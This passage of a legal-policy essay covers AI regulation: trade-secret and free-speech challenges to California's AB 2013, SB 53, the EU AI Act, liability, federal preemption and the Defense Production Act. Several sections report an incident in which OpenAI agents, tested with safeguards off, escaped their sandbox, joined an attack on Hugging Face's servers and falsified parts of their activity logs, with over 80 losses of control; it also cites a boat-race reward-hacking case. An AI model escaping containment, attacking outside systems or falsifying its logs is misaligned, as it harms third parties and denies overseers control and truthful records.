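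Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, compares the required summary to an ingredient label and points out that developers don't have to hand over datasets or source code. But ingredient lists can reveal trade secrets, and in 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose the ingredients of each brand. Rivals would learn very little from a statement that a model was trained on public websites and licensed books, but they could learn a lot from a full list of sources with the amount taken from each. The takings claim therefore depends heavily on how much detail California demands, and "high-level" could be read to require little.

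### The free speech claim

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak, and the result often depends on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses. Under the intermediate test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. A more lenient test applies to factual, uncontroversial information about a product, and the state usually wins unless the requirement is unjustified or too burdensome.

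xAI wants strict scrutiny. It cites a 2024 ruling in favor of Musk's social media company X, which had challenged a California law that made platforms explain how they moderate content such as hate speech. Bernal considered training data more like ordinary product information and applied the intermediate test. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, but wanted more evidence on whether AB 2013 goes further than necessary. He gave xAI a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, which was not enough to suspend the law. He also rejected, for now, xAI's complaint that terms such as "dataset" are too vague, since xAI used the word freely itself.

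Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues for the lenient test. It points out that developers write their own summaries and can describe a dataset without endorsing a political opinion. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, also supports California. Its page on the case, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that accurate information about commercial products helps users make informed decisions.

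xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision on November 18, 2026. The court had not published a ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so AB 2013 remains in force. Another of the court's decisions that month was mixed. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that California can make companies disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but for now cannot make them report indirect emissions or the financial risks of climate change. That may help California defend the parts of AB 2013 that ask for plain facts about a company's own data.

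The Oregon case could matter more for AI oversight than xAI's. xAI objects to publication, so even if it won its takings claim completely, governments could still collect the same information in confidence. PhRMA, in its speech claim, challenges even the duty to report to the agency. One of the three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that making companies explain their prices fails strict scrutiny. PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and in June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's view, as the journalist Steve Scherer (2026) reports in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*. A broad ruling for PhRMA could weaken rules that require AI developers to explain their safety decisions, even if only officials read the explanations.

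### How current rules protect secrets

Most rules for AI developers avoid xAI's main objection by separating what the public sees from what officials see.

| Rule | What the public gets | What officials can get | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | A summary of training data | The same summary | The summary need only be "high-level" |
| California's SB 53 | Safety documents, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Developers can redact, and the reports are exempt from public records requests |
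| EU AI Act | A summary of training data | Technical documents and, if necessary, access to the model and source code | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Normally nothing | Information the president needs to administer the act | Officials who disclose it can go to prison |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years, which preserves the evidence for an investigation. But the law does not set up routine checks on redactions, so a developer that removes too much may never have to justify it.

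The EU AI Act gives officials more access. Its confidentiality article covers source code and trade secrets, and limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary. The European Commission's template for the public summary of training data shows how a regulator can ask for useful information without requiring precise figures. A developer reports the size of its text data by choosing one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Large companies must also name the top 10 percent of the web domains they copied from, by amount of content taken. This list helps rivals more than a size range does, but copyright owners need it to find out whether a developer used their work.

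Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives secrecy the strongest protection. If a company requests confidential treatment, officials cannot publish its information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defense. Anyone who deliberately breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The section works well for collecting sensitive information, but it doesn't help outside experts check the government's conclusions.

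### The bargain with drug and pesticide companies

Drug companies accept much deeper inspection than any AI developer because they cannot sell a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They give the FDA their trial results and manufacturing methods, and its inspectors visit their factories. After approving a drug, the FDA publishes much of its review, but federal law forbids its staff to reveal trade secrets about manufacturing.

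Pesticide law also limits what rivals can gain. For ten years, a competitor normally needs the original company's permission to rely on its data about a new active ingredient, and for some years after that it must pay to do so. The EPA must not knowingly give the data to companies that make or sell pesticides abroad, and people who request the data must declare that they don't work for such a company. A law on frontier AI could contain a similar restriction, although people could easily make a false declaration.

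Trade secrets and strict regulation have coexisted in these industries for decades. But drug companies risk less by disclosing information than AI developers do, because a patent stops competitors from selling the same molecule even after its formula is public. An AI company whose training method leaks may have no such protection. Rules on data use would also be hard to enforce for AI. A pesticide company that relies on a rival's tests has to say so in its application, whereas an AI developer could use a rival's method without telling anyone.

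The United States also does not generally require companies to get approval before releasing an AI model. Without such a requirement, a government has nothing comparable to registration to offer in exchange for trade secrets, so it would have to require disclosure directly.

Experience with drugs also shows the drawback of letting only regulators see the evidence. For years Roche did not release the full reports of its trials of Tamiflu, a flu drug that many governments stockpiled. Independent reviewers from the research network Cochrane eventually obtained them and reported in 2014 that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. They found no good evidence that it kept people out of the hospital. Britain had already spent more than £400 million on it. In 2016 the European Medicines Agency began publishing the clinical reports behind newly approved drugs. In 2020 the EU's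 highest court rejected the argument that officials must presume such reports are confidential.

### Do companies claim too much?

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) quotes Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who complains that large technology companies are often "shielded from public review by laws protecting trade secrets". Nemitz adds that governments are often these companies' customers and have their own reasons for keeping the details secret. His complaint is fair with regard to the public, but it doesn't show that the same laws keep regulators out.

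Oregon's records give some idea of how often companies claim secrecy. By May 2020 drug makers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, or more than four per report. By December 2023 the total had passed 10,500, according to PhRMA, and the state had never published any information that a company had claimed as a secret. Claims are routine, but these numbers don't measure how many of them are false.

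Better evidence comes from the chemical industry. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that companies claimed some information was confidential in about 95 percent of their notices to the EPA about new chemicals. A 1992 EPA study had found extensive problems with unjustified claims. The agency challenged only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. It probably challenged the weakest claims, so the rest may have been more justified, but companies evidently risked little by claiming too much.

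There is less evidence about AI developers. Bernal's ruling shows that xAI asserted trade secrets without saying what was distinctive about its data, though a company in that position also has to avoid revealing the secret in a public complaint. IBM's high score in the 2025 transparency index shows that a company can publish a lot and stay in business, but IBM isn't competing at the frontier, where the details are worth more.

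Developers reply that leaks would help rivals and foreign states, and governments do lose secrets. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of the US commerce secretary, whose department now houses the testing center CAISI. Companies lose secrets too. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. The risk of leaks is a good reason to inspect weights and training methods only on developers' premises, but a much weaker reason to withhold incident records or the results of most safety tests.

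In 2016 Congress moved to discourage excessive confidentiality claims about chemicals without abolishing secrecy. Companies now have to justify most claims when they make them, and the EPA has to review a share of them. Most protection expires after ten years unless the company renews it. California could adopt a similar system for SB 53 by having an official compare a sample of redacted documents with the full versions that developers already have to keep. Ten years of protection would be far too long for AI, though, because many AI secrets lose their value within a year or two.

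## Laws that already apply to AI

Most laws prohibit an act or compensate an injury regardless of the tool used, so a government rarely needs a new statute to punish a harmful use of AI. An employer that illegally turns away older applicants is liable whether a manager or a program rejects them. Baker's first reply to the commentators relies on existing national security statutes, but the ordinary law that covers AI is much broader.

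### Laws that never mention AI

iTutorGroup, which hired English tutors online, had set its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. The federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination sued, and in 2023 the company paid $365,000 to settle.

That case was easy because someone had written the rule down. A model that learns from past decisions can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. In 2025 the student lender Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims that its lending model had done this to Black and Hispanic applicants. Such cases rely on disparate impact, a legal theory that requires no proof of intent. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give these cases low priority, so federal enforcement can weaken even if the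 statutes don't change.

Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that falsely matched people with suspected shoplifters thousands of times. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for security. States have similar laws. California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January 2026 over sexual images that its chatbot Grok made of people without their consent, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

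False advertising is the easiest charge to prove. In 2024 the federal securities regulator fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. The same year Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarizing patient records and advertised an extremely low error rate. The company agreed to be more open about accuracy but paid no penalty. In both cases officials could compare a company's claims with its product without deciding how accurate the product should have been.

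Liability for negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash in which a car using its driver-assistance system killed a young woman, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. A car is clearly a product, but American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is one. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* describes a May 2026 complaint that depends partly on the answer, in which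 Paul Hebert says ChatGPT caused him psychological harm and OpenAI ignored four notifications about suicide. The European Union's new product liability rules expressly include software and apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

Sector regulators can act faster than courts if a company needs their permission to operate. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, without having to win a lawsuit. Cruise had left the dragging out of reports to federal regulators, and it later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Developers of frontier models hold no comparable permit that California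 could suspend.

Medicine also has a permit system. The FDA has authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI. Its authority covers software that the maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. This leaves a large gap, because a general chatbot is usually not covered, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

### Mueller's argument

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, makes a general argument from examples like these in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in late 2025. He rejects the idea that artificial general intelligence could become an autonomous, all-powerful machine and threaten humanity. He thinks it rests on three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have desires and an instinct for self-preservation, and that superior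 calculation brings unlimited physical power. He argues that the myth distracts policymakers from how people use AI and encourages sweeping, potentially authoritarian controls.

In Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, Mueller treats AI as a collection of applications and would govern each through its own laws and institutions. He says copyright law can deal with data scraping, while the FDA, drug companies and doctors can oversee medical AI. He blames misbehavior by AI systems on badly specified goals, which he says programmers can fix. In one boat-racing game, for example, a program learned to circle the course collecting points instead of finishing the race.

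His copyright example is half convincing, because copyright law made one developer pay heavily but did little to restrict what developers can train. Akin Gump's *More Allegations Against OpenAI Dismissed* reports that in 2024 a federal judge dismissed several of authors' claims against OpenAI, including negligence, but let part of their unfair competition claim continue. In another case, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use.

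Mueller's account of misbehavior fits the Hugging Face break-in quite well. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test, much as the boat program was trying to get points. But his policy conclusion fits the break-in badly. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so they were not part of a medical, financial or other application, and no sector regulator was responsible for them. The problem was not easy to fix either, since OpenAI's first repairs held for less than two days. People who doubt that machines will ever be all-powerful can still want rules for the laboratories that test them.

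### Laws written for AI

Three laws place duties directly on the developers of advanced models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP; makers and users of "high-risk" systems | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California |
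| Main duties | Document models; above the threshold, also test them, reduce risks, secure them and report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | For model developers, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
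| Start | In stages from 2025 to 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's law is the broadest. Since February 2025 it has banned a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of revenue. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August, but the European Commission could not fine those developers until August 2, 2026, so it has had its main power over them for only four months. Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due in August 2026, but that May negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

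SB 53 leaves more to the companies. The framework it requires must explain how a developer manages catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The California State Assembly's analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a company can comply by making modest promises and keeping them. But a large developer must follow its own framework and may not make misleading statements about it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

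Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls SB 53 a way out of a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, the public may suffer serious harm. The law therefore makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use to write later laws. This approach is reasonable only if the state checks the evidence. At an August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

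The maximum fine, $1 million, is also small for such large companies. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Under the EU's formula, a company with $30 billion in annual revenue could owe $900 million.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1. The version legislators passed in 2025 counted some dangerous behavior by a model as a safety incident even if nobody was hurt. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the governor negotiated amendments before signing it to align many of its provisions with California's law. Illinois has since enacted a law on frontier AI too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus around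 published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### When an agent breaks into another company

The attack on Hugging Face is a test case for both kinds of law. OpenAI had turned off its models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack, and about 700 agents joined an attack on another company's servers.

The main federal hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, said that if a foreign state had carried out the same attack, it would probably have violated the act and led to an indictment or sanctions. Prosecuting OpenAI would be much harder. The act punishes people who enter a computer knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI's staff had told the models to hack a test system, not Hugging Face.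 Even the act's provision on reckless damage requires intentional access. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers, or persuade a court to treat a program's goal as the company's intent.

Hugging Face could sue. The hacking statute allows civil suits by victims who lose at least $5,000, but the same problem of intent would arise, and the statute rules out claims for negligently designed software. An ordinary negligence claim looks stronger. Hugging Face could argue that a careful company would have stopped the tests after its agents reached the internet in May. A California law that took effect in 2026 also stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But California courts often refuse negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, so Hugging Face might have to show damage to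 its property.

State attorneys general can sue without being victims themselves. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, asking the court to impose civil penalties and make the company change its practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also invokes public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public. It alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested its models under strict control, while missing or ignoring signs of escape. Like Mueller, the state dismisses talk of "rogue" machines. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and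 tested them in a flawed environment.

The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counts violations. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $200,000. If each customer OpenAI misled counted as one, the maximum could be far higher. A court order about how OpenAI must contain its models could matter more than either penalty.

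SB 53 played a much smaller part because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

The law excludes evaluations only in a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developers in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and only when the tests are designed to provoke such deception. KQED says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking. Its agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. California could have argued that this falsification required a report, but it would still have had to show that it materially increased catastrophic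 risk.

European rules might have required more. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The code could apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, if OpenAI had already released that model in Europe, but it is less likely to cover the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage.

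Before the attack, no American law required OpenAI to get permission for the test, meet a minimum containment standard or let an outside auditor inspect its systems. OpenAI also did not have to tell the state in May that agents had reached the internet. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, but set no standard for how strong a sandbox must be.

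SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included some autonomous behavior that raised the risk of serious harm. It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the attack, but auditors with a legal mandate would have had more freedom than METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local reports that the two nonprofits agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the failures.

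### The limits of liability

Legislators deliberately reduced liability when they wrote these laws. After the fight over SB 1047, state bills moved toward transparency and away from liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. People who suffer harm must therefore rely mostly on general law, which is slow. The Tesla verdict came more than six years after the crash, and a California nuisance case against makers of lead paint took 19 years to reach a $305 million settlement. Frontier models become obsolete in months, so a developer may have replaced a model several times before a court rules on how it was tested.

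Courts can influence behavior before any harm occurs, because companies try to avoid expensive verdicts. This works best for harms that companies can foresee and afford to pay for. If a catastrophe would cost more than a company is worth, the company could not pay the full damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the catastrophe.

Plaintiffs also have to prove causation. The Florida Attorney General alleges in a consumer protection suit that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters and encouraged suicides. To win compensation for a particular death, a family would usually have to show that the chatbot's answers made a real difference, even though the person had other sources of information and other reasons to act. The chatbot's developer holds much of the evidence. In the Tesla case, Tesla said it did not have important data from the car, but an expert for the plaintiffs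 eventually recovered it.

When an agent escapes and does no damage, there is no injured party to bring a lawsuit. Many escapes can stay hidden as a result, and OpenAI had publicly described only a few of its more than 80 losses of control. California learned the number by investigating. It served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, a few weeks after the Alabama Attorney General (2026) had issued one over the same attack, and there are reports of an FTC investigation into several developers, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California has so far learned more about OpenAI's escapes by using these powers under general law than it has through SB 53. But California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and sent mostly public material and redacted messages. A subpoena also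 usually comes after someone has noticed a problem.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly, anonymized summary of the incidents reported to it, the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes. The summary may contain very little unless the legislature lowers the threshold. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

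### The federal effort to override state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on AI, but it has rejected two attempts to do so. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later that year supporters of preemption tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left it out.

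President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to consider withholding some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The law firm Ropes & Gray doubts that this will succeed. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so companies have to obey state laws until a court strikes them down. The government could argue that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court recently held that a state law is not invalid just because it has effects in other states. The government could also argue that state AI laws conflict with federal law, but the order acknowledges that there is no national standard for them to conflict with.

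In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. No state law described here lets officials block unsafe models, so the Senate draft could strengthen oversight. Suspending the state laws without a federal replacement would leave frontier developers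 with few specific duties in the United States.

Most preemption proposals would exempt "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that do not single out AI. The White House's recommendations of March 2026 show why this exemption is difficult to apply. They would let states enforce general laws against fraud and to protect consumers, but not regulate AI development. California's suit against OpenAI does both, because it uses the Unfair Competition Law, which applies to every business in the state, to change how the company tests its models. OpenAI could argue that an order to build stronger sandboxes regulates development, even if it comes from a general law.

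Courts have accepted similar arguments in other industries. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not use their general consumer protection laws against misleading airline fare advertisements, because Congress had preempted state laws "relating to" fares. In 2008 it held that federal approval of certain medical devices blocks many negligence and product liability suits over them, even though the duties those suits enforce apply to all products. Both rulings depended on the wording of a federal statute. One version of the 2025 ban would have spared general laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A developer sued for negligence could have argued that the claim was such a burden, and judges would have had to decide case by case how much ordinary law still applied to AI.

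## The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), Baker's main example of an existing power over AI, gives the president powers to direct industry. Congress passed it in 1950, when the United States needed factories to supply the Korean War. Four of its original seven titles expired in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Titles I, III and VII remain. The act's drafters had steel and tanks in mind, but Baker argues that it covers AI because Congress has since extended it to critical technologies and to infrastructure such as public health.

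### What the act lets a president do

Under Title I the president can make a company put a government contract ahead of its other work. Officials give such a contract one of two ratings. A DO order takes priority over commercial orders, and a DX order, for the most urgent needs, takes priority over both. The contractor can pass the rating down to its suppliers. The government uses this power routinely, with the Defense Department alone rating about 300,000 contracts a year. Baker suggests that the government could use the power to get chips or, in a crisis, cloud computing ahead of other customers.

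It is less clear that the government can make a company accept a contract for something it does not already sell. The statute mentions "acceptance" of orders, but the Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied". Officials and companies settled the matter case by case during the pandemic.

Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them. Under section 101(b), the president can use this power in civilian markets only after finding that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian supply. Presidents Trump and Biden both made these findings for pandemic supplies. Chips fit this test better than models do because chips are scarce, while a company can copy a model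 at almost no cost.

Title III lets the government pay for production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Baker's examples include an American alternative to ASML's lithography machines and guaranteed purchases of labeled data for intelligence agencies. In March 2023 Biden authorized spending on circuit boards and chip packaging, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 assessment from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI adds that the government could attach conditions to the money, such as a duty to report training runs. Frontier developers have little reason to accept money on those terms, since Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter of 2026 was about as large as the $10 billion that Congress provided for all pandemic work under the act in 2021.

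Section 705, part of Title VII, lets the president demand information by regulation or subpoena. The Commerce Department mostly uses it to survey industries that the military depends on, and these surveys tend to be narrow. In November 2026, for example, the department and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what is holding back 3D printing in defense production, according to Newsroom America. Commerce has not published a survey of the American AI industry since 1994. Baker thinks section 705 could matter as much for AI as Title I does, because officials could use it to forecast breakthroughs.

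Section 708, also in Title VII, lets competing companies make government-approved agreements and gives them a defense against antitrust lawsuits.

The act covers universities less clearly than companies. Its definition of a "person" includes any organized group, which should be broad enough to include universities. But the Commerce Department's regulations mention academic institutions when covering surveys but not when covering priority contracts. Baker thinks the statute's broad definition should prevail, though a university told to put government work first might, in his view, sue over academic freedom.

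A president also cannot use the act to draft engineers, because Title I excludes employment contracts. Sections 703 and 710 let agencies hire experts outside the normal civil service rules, take on unpaid ones, and keep a reserve of executives for emergencies, though the reserve had no active units when LawAI wrote. Pay is the main obstacle to hiring experts. Baker calculated that an agency could offer at most $207,000 at 2019 rates, while a new computer science PhD could earn as much as $600,000 at a leading technology company.

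### The reporting rule of 2023

Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first major use of the act to oversee AI. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security. Until the department wrote its own definition, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the models' weights, how those weights were protected, and how the models performed in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

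The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 29 days at the efficiency assumed earlier. Officials would therefore have known about any site that could produce a covered model within a month, regardless of who was renting it.

The order did not name the section of the act it used, but LawAI concludes from its wording and the Commerce Department's later statements that the order relied mainly on section 705. The department was collecting reports by late January 2024. That September it proposed a regulation to make them quarterly but never issued a final version. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

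No court ruled on whether the reporting duty was legal, so that question remains unsettled. Trump revoked the executive order but not section 705, so the Commerce Department could still send OpenAI a compulsory questionnaire about the more than 80 times it lost control of its agents. The federal government has so far chosen to rely mainly on information that developers volunteer.

### Reporting and vetting

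In May 2026, after reports that the Trump administration was considering a review system for frontier models, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president could not use the DPA to make companies take part. Dean Ball wrote the private governance proposal discussed earlier, and Kevin Frazier directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas. They call Title VII a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the act. In their view, its information power exists to find weak points in the supply chains the country would need in a war. They conclude that forcing a company to hand over a model "does not fit neatly" into any part of the act.

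LawAI is more optimistic about section 705. It calls the public arguments against the Biden order "legally dubious", though it concedes the order was unusual. Earlier surveys took a snapshot of an industry, whereas this one had no end date. The order also came in peacetime, and President George H. W. Bush had warned in 1992 that peacetime use of section 705 would intrude on business owners. LawAI agrees with Ball and Frazier on the larger point, since it thinks a comprehensive licensing system would need new legislation.

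Much of the disagreement comes from conflating reporting with vetting. The Biden order required companies to report test results, but not to get permission before a release. LawAI has the better argument on reporting. Section 705 covers information that the president considers "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act, and the armed forces now use frontier models, so the models' reliability is a matter of defense supply.

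Ball and Frazier have the better argument on vetting. They accept that section 705 lets officials inspect a company's records and property, which might include a model on its servers, but this does not let officials delay the model's release. Judges have also become less likely to read an old statute broadly since June 2024, when the Supreme Court told them to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

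Ball and Frazier propose a voluntary system instead. Developers would give the testing center CAISI access to a new model two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious danger, it would warn CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which could use an emergency fund to pay for help for vulnerable organizations. Ball and Frazier expect developers to agree because a company that skipped the test and then enabled a wave of cyberattacks would face a public backlash. That incentive is weakest for a company that thinks nobody will trace the attacks to its model.

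### Can a power to mobilize industry restrain it?

Critics of the 2023 order argued that the DPA "is about production… not restriction". This is a weak objection to the reporting rule, because a company can answer questions and keep producing. It is a much better objection to using the act to slow AI development or block a model.

The act's powers extend to restriction. In October 1950 officials used the act to ban the construction of new buildings for entertainment, such as bowling alleys and racetracks, to save materials. Section 102 makes it a crime to hoard goods the president has designated as scarce. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting masks and gloves without its approval. The FEMA rule is an exception to LawAI's statement that no administration has used that power since the Cold War.

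All three restrictions were meant to move scarce goods to more urgent uses. Blocking a dangerous model would have a different purpose, because the government would want nobody to have it. Recent uses of the act also fit the critics' description. In 2026 Trump invoked it to raise output of munitions (CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*) and of gasoline and diesel (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the act has become a general tool of economic intervention, but the abuse he describes is subsidizing favored industries.

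LawAI describes two ways to turn Title I into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet its safety requirements, or order developers that don't meet them to prioritize work other than building dangerous models. LawAI calls this "unprecedentedly aggressive" and thinks it unlikely.

Filling all of OpenAI's computers with priority orders to stop it from training new models would also be expensive. Baker notes that the act does not require companies to accept less than fair market value. At $2.60 per chip-hour, a year's use of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents (8,760 hours each) would cost about $40 billion. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for everything it planned to do under the act in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

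An allocation order might cost less, but the government would need a genuine defense use for the chips. Courts can reject an official reason they consider a pretext, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when the Commerce Department tried to add a citizenship question to the census. If officials said they needed OpenAI's chips for weapons research and then left them idle, a judge could easily see that the real aim was to stop OpenAI.

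### Seizing a company

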